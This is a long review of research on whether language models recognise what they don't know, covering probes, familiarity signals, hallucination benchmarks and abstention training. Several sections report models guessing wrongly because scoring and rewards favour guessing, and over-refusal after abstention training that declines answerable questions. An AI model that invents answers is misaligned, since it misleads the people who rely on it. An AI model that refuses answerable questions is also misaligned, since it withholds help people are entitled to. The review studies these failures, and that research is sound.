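The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it has no record of him. Without the chat format, it completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model therefore refuses when it is acting as the assistant, but still guesses when it is completing plain text.

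Changing the features by hand mostly supports this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, and weakening them for Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large, which suggests these features are only part of the mechanism.

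The pathway can fail because it responds to the name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. When researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

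This is one example, but it separates familiarity (the model recognises the subject) from answerability (it can give the particular fact). Models often recognise a subject but can't give a particular fact about it. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on several facts about each of 3,669 subjects. For 1,865 of them, or 51%, the model could recall at least one fact and failed on at least one other.

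Models can also fail in the opposite way, by making up an answer about an unfamiliar subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) links this failure to the kind of fact requested. For some relations, a single simple formula turns the model's representation of almost any subject into a plausible answer. The paper's hypothesis is that the model can then easily produce an answer about a subject it has never seen, which hides its lack of knowledge. For other relations, the model needs information about the individual subject, so it should be more likely to decline to answer when the subject is unfamiliar.

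### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can detect mistakes about familiar subjects. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and that association leads to a right answer about where he studied but a wrong one about where he was born.

They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained classifiers to separate right answers from each kind of error:

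| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes caught most errors in which the model drew little on the subject (unassociated errors), but did only somewhat better than chance on the others (associated errors). Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Refusal training gave a similar split. The model learned to decline 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors when it was trained on that kind.

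Some of this gap comes from how the two groups are defined. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average right answer does, so associated errors were bound to resemble right answers in at least that respect. They made up 16% of all errors. Among the least-viewed subjects, about 1% of errors were associated, compared with 29% among the most-viewed, so nearly all errors about rare subjects are of the kind that probes detect well.

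### Familiar names and unreliable answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and accuracy in four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The four had 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer.

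Brzezinka analysed the activations at the last token of the prompt with an ordinary linear probe and with measures of how concentrated the activity was. One measure was the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>² over all neurons in a layer, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is neuron *i*'s share of the layer's total squared activation. It equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and 1/*n* if *n* neurons share it equally. The study also used entropy, a related measure of spread.

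The better of the two concentration measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 in every model and every group, and the probe reached 0.99–1.00. The study reports the best layer for each model, which raises the score expected by chance above 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels, the best layer still reached 0.70–0.74 about one time in twenty, but the real scores are far higher. Choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing on the other half still gave 0.93–0.97 for concentration.

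The main result is probably due in part, but not mostly, to invented names being odd strings of letters. Concentration separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well as in the main result, at 0.97–1.00. It separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, at 0.70–0.82.

Accuracy followed a very different pattern. Another model graded five answers about each famous athlete, first under a strict rule and then under a more lenient one that allowed omissions and cut-off sentences.

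| Bielik model | AUROC of probe, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes with all five answers right, strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

If a system used this signal to block every obscure and invented athlete and let every famous one through, the 1.5B model would still give at least one wrong answer about 36 of the 42 famous athletes, even under lenient judging. The smaller models typically identified the athlete correctly and then made up achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

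The same signals did poorly at predicting which famous athletes the model would get right. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes the model got right and eight it got wrong, concentration scored 0.68–0.78, barely different from what choosing the best layer can produce by chance. The probe scored 0.58–0.93. Brzezinka treats the highest score, from the 11B model, as suggestive because that comparison included only nine athletes with errors. With 42 athletes, the study didn't find a dependable signal of accuracy, but it can't rule out a useful one.

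### Looking for a signal about one fact

Other studies that trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly give more reason to think that models carry some information about answerability. Tamoyan and colleagues trained a probe on the activations just before the model would state an attribute, such as the director of a film. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

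They also tested whether the probe still worked when the prompt changed. The table gives its accuracy for Gemma 2 2B, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 0.90 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 80.2% | 0.88 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 79.7% | 0.88 |
| Unrelated sentence first | 79.1% | 0.87 |
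| Same request first put as a question | 75.6% | 0.86 |
| Facts about other subjects first | 75.3% | 0.85 |
| Other facts about the same subject first | 65.0% | 0.77 |

Punctuation and irrelevant text had little effect on accuracy. Rephrasing the request as a question lowered it more, and adding other facts about the same subject lowered it most. This may be because such facts change what the model can recall, as Gekhman and colleagues found in their experiments on thinking. A label based on the original prompt might then be wrong for the new one. For most of the changes, AUROC fell less than accuracy, which means the ranking of facts remained more reliable than the cut-off between known and forgotten. An operator might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by choosing a new cut-off.

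This study's definition of a known fact is also very loose. A fact counted as known if more of the right answer's tokens ranked among the model's 500 most probable than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A fact could therefore count as known even if the right token ranked 400th and the model answered wrongly. The probe might also do well by combining how famous the subject is with how hard the attribute is to recall, since a film's release year may be easier to recall than its composer. Testing the probe on the same attribute of equally famous subjects would show whether it detects anything about the individual fact.

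Studies that check whether the model's answers were actually right or wrong usually find a weaker signal before the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in an older Gemma chat model, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best direction they found predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, the same direction was active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

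*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared probes at different points in the text. Probes at the end of the question had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.87 across its tests. Probes at the last token of the answer had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.96 and did better in every test. Much of the useful information therefore appears only after the model has produced an answer, when a system could still withhold that answer.

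The signal present before the model answers carries over to new material. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

### What the probes can't show

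A probe is trained on labelled examples, so researchers must first find out what the model knows. The concentration measure in the Bielik study needs no training, but the study still used labels to choose the layer. Labels based on a model's answers also can't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has stored but can't retrieve.

Many of the highest scores also come from clear cases. Ferrando and colleagues dropped partly known subjects, Tamoyan and colleagues dropped facts of middling probability, and the classifier in the Arabic and English fact map was given no weakly known facts. In a second study, reported in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) also covered the middle of the range, using 1,200 real Polish subjects spread evenly over ten bands of page views, plus 240 invented ones. Bielik-11B's probe separated real from invented names with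 an AUROC of 0.93, compared with almost 1.00 for famous against invented athletes. The largest Gemma 4, Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the study scored 0.86–0.90. A classifier given only the letters of each name reached 0.79, so spelling alone reveals a good deal about whether a name is real.

Popularity is harder to separate from familiarity, but in some models the probes seem to measure more than popularity. For Llama 3 8B, page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probes' 0.91–0.93. In the Bielik models, the probe's score also rose with page views, with rank correlations of 0.35–0.57. However, Brzezinka found that for Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B the score still helped predict errors after accounting for page views and the type of subject. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the score's correlation with page views was at most 0.11, even though the probes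 could tell real names from invented ones.

### Detecting and acting

When a subject is unfamiliar, models fail mostly because they don't act on the signal. The Bielik models declined only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. Yet a probe could tell these names from famous ones almost perfectly. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, declined all five times it was asked about 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

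In the second study, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, another Polish-adapted model, never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 12B declined 62% of the time when the subject was invented and 44% when it was real. Among real subjects, it declined 52–64% of the time for people but only 3% for cities, so its refusals seem to reflect a cautious policy about biographies more than what the model knows.

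Steering shows that a familiarity signal can control this policy in Gemma. Brzezinka computed the average difference between the model's activations for famous athletes and for the rest, then added or subtracted it at one layer. Subtracting it raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random patterns of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the text nonsensical. However, Brzezinka steered every token of the answer and tested the method on the same athletes used to compute the difference, so the experiment does not show that the signal normally controls refusals.

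When a model recognises a subject, such as Karpathy or Lewandowski, but lacks the requested fact, probes for answerability are well short of reliable before the answer begins. Even a policy that used familiarity perfectly as a signal would let these errors through.

A model's judgement of whether it can answer a question can also become outdated. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the probability of "yes" with the result. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, this judgement depended most on layers about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work on other models located stored facts about a third of the way through.

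That separation would help explain a result from Fu and colleagues, who trained seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the models' judgement of which questions they could answer fell in six. Most of the falls were small, between 0.02 and 0.04. In Qwen2.5-3B, though, AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, while accuracy rose from 39% to 51%.

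## Why do models answer when they do not know, and can training stop it?

The seen-once bound makes some errors unavoidable for a calibrated base model, but later training could teach the model to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal refusal pathway suggests that such training can work. Yet many models still answer questions about subjects that their internal activity marks as unfamiliar. One explanation is that the tests developers use to compare models, and much of the training, reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

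### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may get a lower rating than an answer with some invented details.

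Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. Kalai and colleagues give their results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. The instructions would state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

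*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats declining only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 3 points at a threshold of 0.75:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |
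| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer at the first threshold and decline at the second. (The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, apparently a slip, since 0.75 ÷ 0.25 is 3.)

The threshold should be stated because a hidden one favours models that answer when unsure on some tests and models that abstain on others. With a stated threshold, one model can perform best at every threshold, provided it has a usable estimate of its own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to the main tests developers already compete on. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

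This is an argument from incentives, and the paper includes no experiment showing that a test's scoring makes models guess. Because a test score doesn't change a finished model's weights, scoring can affect behaviour only through developers, who may release whichever version scores best or use the same right-or-wrong rule as the reward during training. Researchers who train models to abstain have since tested the effect of that reward.

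### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

The example answers used in fine-tuning could also encourage hallucination. People or other models write these answers, and some contain facts that the model being trained doesn't know. Several researchers had suggested that training a model to give such answers would teach it to make things up.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 on PaLM 2-S, using the facts they had sorted by how reliably the model recalled them. They fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised every example, they did a lot. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the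 variation in test accuracy, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of all examples that were known facts the model had fitted, and *U* is the share that were unknown facts it had fitted. In the most extreme version, which used only unknown facts, the model at its best stopping point still got 95.6% of the facts it had known best before fine-tuning right. After 50 passes, it got 55.8% of them right.

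Accuracy also fell on types of questions that the fine-tuning hadn't covered. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

Newer experiments point to a different cause, which is that the new names resemble ones the model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. The researchers then fine-tuned on invented facts with different kinds of names. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million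 new facts.

Neither a habit of making things up nor a shortage of storage space should depend on what the new names look like. Kaplan and colleagues conclude instead that the new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar subjects.

That kind of damage is easier to prevent. When the researchers updated only the model's attention layers, it learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. For cases where the model should learn the new facts, they used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on the old ones.

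The effect may be modest in ordinary use. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, lowered accuracy on known facts by only 2.6 points from where the model started, though this was 7.4 points below the highest level in any run.

Both studies count errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, so they don't explain why a model answers questions it never could. A smaller experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is more relevant. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". When training was stopped at the best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all the questions, that is about 36% right and 22% wrong, while the model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained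 with "I don't know" therefore lost one right answer for about every five wrong ones it avoided.

### How often current models decline

Jackson and colleagues released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The two main measures are the hallucination rate and the net score, which is a percentage of all questions. Each wrong answer deducts one point from the net score, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, though the prompt doesn't state a numerical threshold.

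At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but it guessed less and had the highest net score, 4.8.

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' net scores. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it declines or gets partly right. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, should therefore be about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%,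 though rounding in the published figures allows 51% to 63%. The most accurate model on the test thus still tends to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, and its net score is high because it usually does have the right one.

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions in November 2025. The change of questions probably explains little of that difference, because the rate counts only responses that weren't fully right, and few of those come from questions that nearly every model gets right.

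A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, but it can't be right on more than about two-thirds of them. Otherwise its net score would be above 64, and it would displace one of the three Fable 5.2 settings in the top places.

Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the penalty that corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if it answered about half the questions or more correctly. This assumes that neither model changes its behaviour, but a model that follows stated thresholds well would decline to answer more often as the penalty rises.

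### Questions a model should not be able to answer

AA-Omniscience mixes questions that a model can answer with ones that it can't. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote questions that models should mostly decline. Their set, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions of each of four kinds:

- invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works
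- real events after the models' training cutoffs
- true but very obscure facts
- values that the researchers blacked out of a document in the prompt

The researchers tested 14 models without thinking or search. A program sorted each response as a refusal, a hedged answer, a plain right answer or a plain wrong one, and the researchers then asked the model how confident it was. The overall score, from 0 to 1, weights the share of responses that are refusals or hedges at 30%, the share that are not plain wrong answers at 45%, and the calibration of the plain answers at 25%. The results for seven of the models follow, with the shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published component scores.

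| Model | Refused or hedged | Plain right answer | Plain wrong answer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.31 |

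Claude Sonnet 5 declined less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave more wrong answers, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy much better.

The weights give a refusal a higher score than a plain right answer. A refusal counts towards both of the first two parts and earns 0.75, while a plain right answer counts only towards the second and earns 0.45. An accuracy-only test has the opposite bias. The bias towards refusal matters most for the obscure facts, where 23.6% of responses were plain right answers, so the models clearly knew some of them. Obscure facts also had the lowest average score, 0.395.

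Models differed most on invented subjects, with scores from 0.11 to 0.93. Models that scored well on these also tended to score well on events after the cutoff (a correlation of 0.95). About those later events, 4.8% of responses gave the right answer outright. These could be lucky guesses, inferences from earlier events, or facts that reached the training text despite the stated cutoff.

The blacked-out documents had the highest average, 0.68, which still understates how well models did. Any value a model supplies for a blacked-out passage counts as wrong, so the calibration part of the score depends only on how confident the model was in a few invented values. In a comparison using 259 of the documents, models refused or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, and gave the correct value in 99.2% when the researchers restored it.

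Scores on these documents barely correlated with scores on the other three categories, though with only 14 models the estimates are rough. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents and tenth on invented subjects, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented subjects. A model that declines to describe a made-up institute may still invent a figure that is missing from a report, so developers should test for each behavior separately.

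The models' rankings are more reliable than their exact scores. Two people labelled a sample of 560 responses. Compared with the final human labels, the program understated the share of refusals and hedges by about 14 percentage points. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still ranked highest, and no model moved more than three places. Except for the blacked-out documents, the set also lacks matching questions that a model should answer, so a high score could reflect either good judgement or a general reluctance to answer.

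### Rewarding "I don't know"

R-Tuning, an earlier training method, also replaces answers with "I don't know." It samples a model's answers to find questions the model is uncertain about, relabels those questions, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The usual drawback is over-refusal, in which the model also declines questions it could have answered.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. They sample a group of responses to each question and train the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards set a confidence threshold for answering, just as the penalty for wrong answers does on a test. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and declining *d*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is greater than *d* only when *p* is greater than (1 + *d*)/2. If the reward for declining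 is 0, the threshold is 0.5. If it is −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than declining.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, training and testing it on different questions from Natural Questions. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 points per wrong answer to their results.

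| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It raised accuracy by almost 18 points and eliminated refusals. Qwen2.5 7B, which had declined 32.5% of the questions before this training, also declined none afterwards. These results directly support the incentive argument, at least for small models. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, found that training models to reason can weaken abstention. The results above may help explain this, because reasoning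 training commonly rewards only right answers.

The three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It prevented most wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, and training could collapse. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals. The refusals earn the higher reward, so the model learns to decline more and more, even on questions it might have learned to answer. In the least stable runs, the model soon declined every question. All responses then earned the same reward, so none was above average and learning stopped.

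KARL avoids this by changing the reward from question to question. If at least one response in the group is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its recall before it learns to decline. When all the first-stage questions used that reward, the model stopped declining, and the second stage couldn't restore refusals because there were none left to reward.

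KARL is 4 points more accurate than the untrained model, which supports Gao and colleagues' presentation of it as a way to cut hallucinations without losing accuracy. But compared with training on the right-or-wrong reward, KARL lowers the rate of wrong answers by 27 points and accuracy by 13.6 points, so it loses about one right answer for every two wrong answers it avoids.

KARL isn't the best choice at every threshold, either. Compared with the three-level reward, it produces 7.8 percentage points more correct answers but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher only at thresholds below 0.6, where the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct one. The extra wrong answers may be partly due to KARL's lenient test of what the model knows. A single lucky answer in a group is enough for KARL to penalize declining as heavily as a wrong answer.

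Over-refusal can also spread to other kinds of question. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the untrained Llama model got 81.7% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 87.8% of the questions and got 10.3% right. After KARL, it still got 80.0% right. The three-level reward raised refusals on a set of reasoning puzzles from 2.1% to 28.1%, even though all the training questions were about facts.

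### Teaching reasoning models to stop

Models that reason before answering have additional ways to go wrong. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In one, a model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion, then suddenly guesses. In the other, it finds the right answer early but keeps reasoning until it settles on a wrong one.

To correct this, they had GPT-4 write examples of shorter reasoning that considers several candidate answers. For questions the model had answered correctly at least once in repeated tries, the reasoning confirms the right candidate. For the others, the reasoning ends with "I don't know" because no candidate has good evidence. They fine-tuned the models on these examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning, using rewards of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, those rewards favour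 answering whenever the chance of being right is over 25%, a lenient threshold.

The table compares BARREL with ordinary reinforcement learning that has no reward for declining. The figures are averages over 3,000 questions from three collections.

| Model | Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Ordinary | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | BARREL | 40.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |
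| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Ordinary | 28.7% | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BARREL | 28.3% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 50.6% | 0.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | BARREL | 50.5% | 29.9% | 19.6% |

Two of the three models lost almost no accuracy, and the third lost 6.5 points. BARREL also includes fine-tuning on GPT-4's examples, which the ordinary training lacks, so the reward for declining may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues isolated the reward's effect in a separate test. When they gave refusals the same reward as wrong answers, the model almost never declined, even though it had already learned to do so from the examples. When they set the reward for refusals too high, it declined too often.

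Simpler methods worked less well. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the original models' prompts raised refusals to only between 3% and 5%. Yang and colleagues also used a probe to withhold some of the ordinarily trained Qwen3-8B's answers. This left 41.6% right and 36.1% wrong, both worse than BARREL's results.

The training carried over to harder questions. The two R1-Distill models answer only about 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and after BARREL they declined most of them. They also declined more than 96% of a set of questions that have no answer. Their accuracy on a mathematics test changed little, from 81.8% to 81.0% for the Llama model and from 85.6% to 86.8% for the Qwen model.

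Training models to abstain will probably remain least effective on familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse still answered most of the questions on which its errors resemble recall. Rewarding a model for declining can't help much if nothing in the model indicates that its answer is wrong.

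## Are smaller models worse at recognising their own ignorance?

Training can teach a model with 8 billion parameters to decline many questions it would otherwise get wrong. Small models still have a reputation for being unaware of their limits, and some early research supports it. This could refer to three different failings, and size affects each differently. A small model might state more confidence than its accuracy justifies (poor calibration). It might be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones (poor discrimination). Or its confidence might be informative, but it answers even when that confidence is low.

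### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models (without chat training) ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger the model, the more closely the probabilities it gave to the letters matched how often those answers were right. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made even the largest model less accurate and less well calibrated, and it chose the new option too rarely.

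Open questions have no lettered options to compare, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They call the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models.

The models were judging different answers, though, and small models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. The large models therefore did better at a harder task, which strengthens the case that size helps. But on programming problems, small models' answers were nearly always wrong, so a small model could score well just by rating all its answers as false.

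A second measure is P(IK), the probability that "I know". Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. The 52B model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the model also reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Larger models generally transferred this ability to new tasks better.

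P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model, which would not be self-knowledge. To check, the researchers compared two 12B models, A and B, trained on different text, using the trivia questions that only one of them got right:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would have shown a much larger gap. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they have a better general sense of which questions are hard.

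Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, also found that larger models did better. Their test set, SelfAware, mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as questions that science has not settled. Nobody can answer these, so recognising them depends more on knowledge of the world than on knowledge of one's own gaps.

### Knowing when to stop

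Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, controlled what the models had learned by fine-tuning them on the diaries of invented people. Each person had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document with a few lines such as "Time: Morning". The model then had to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer was correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none, so the model had to stop at the right point.

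With 8,000 diarists, the smallest models in two families, OPT and Pythia, produced a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models in both families usually produced the right number. The size at which models improved differed between families. An OPT model with 125 million parameters did far better on the largest sets of diaries than a Pythia model with 160 million. Flan-T5, a third family, began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest sets.

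When the researchers merged each person's entries into one document, every Flan-T5 model they tested was almost perfectly accurate. The models' failures came from difficulty collecting facts from separate documents and recognising when there were no more, rather than from poor memory. A model faces a similar task when someone asks for everything it knows about an obscure composer.

But the experiment is weak evidence about the models people use now. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and the change often came well below 1 billion. The training data also included worked answers for 90% of the diarists, so a larger training set gave the models more practice at the task as well as more to remember.

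### Confidence that stays the same

An easy way to get a confidence score from a chat model is to ask for one. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Larger models had lower calibration error, but the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests and showed no clear trend with size.

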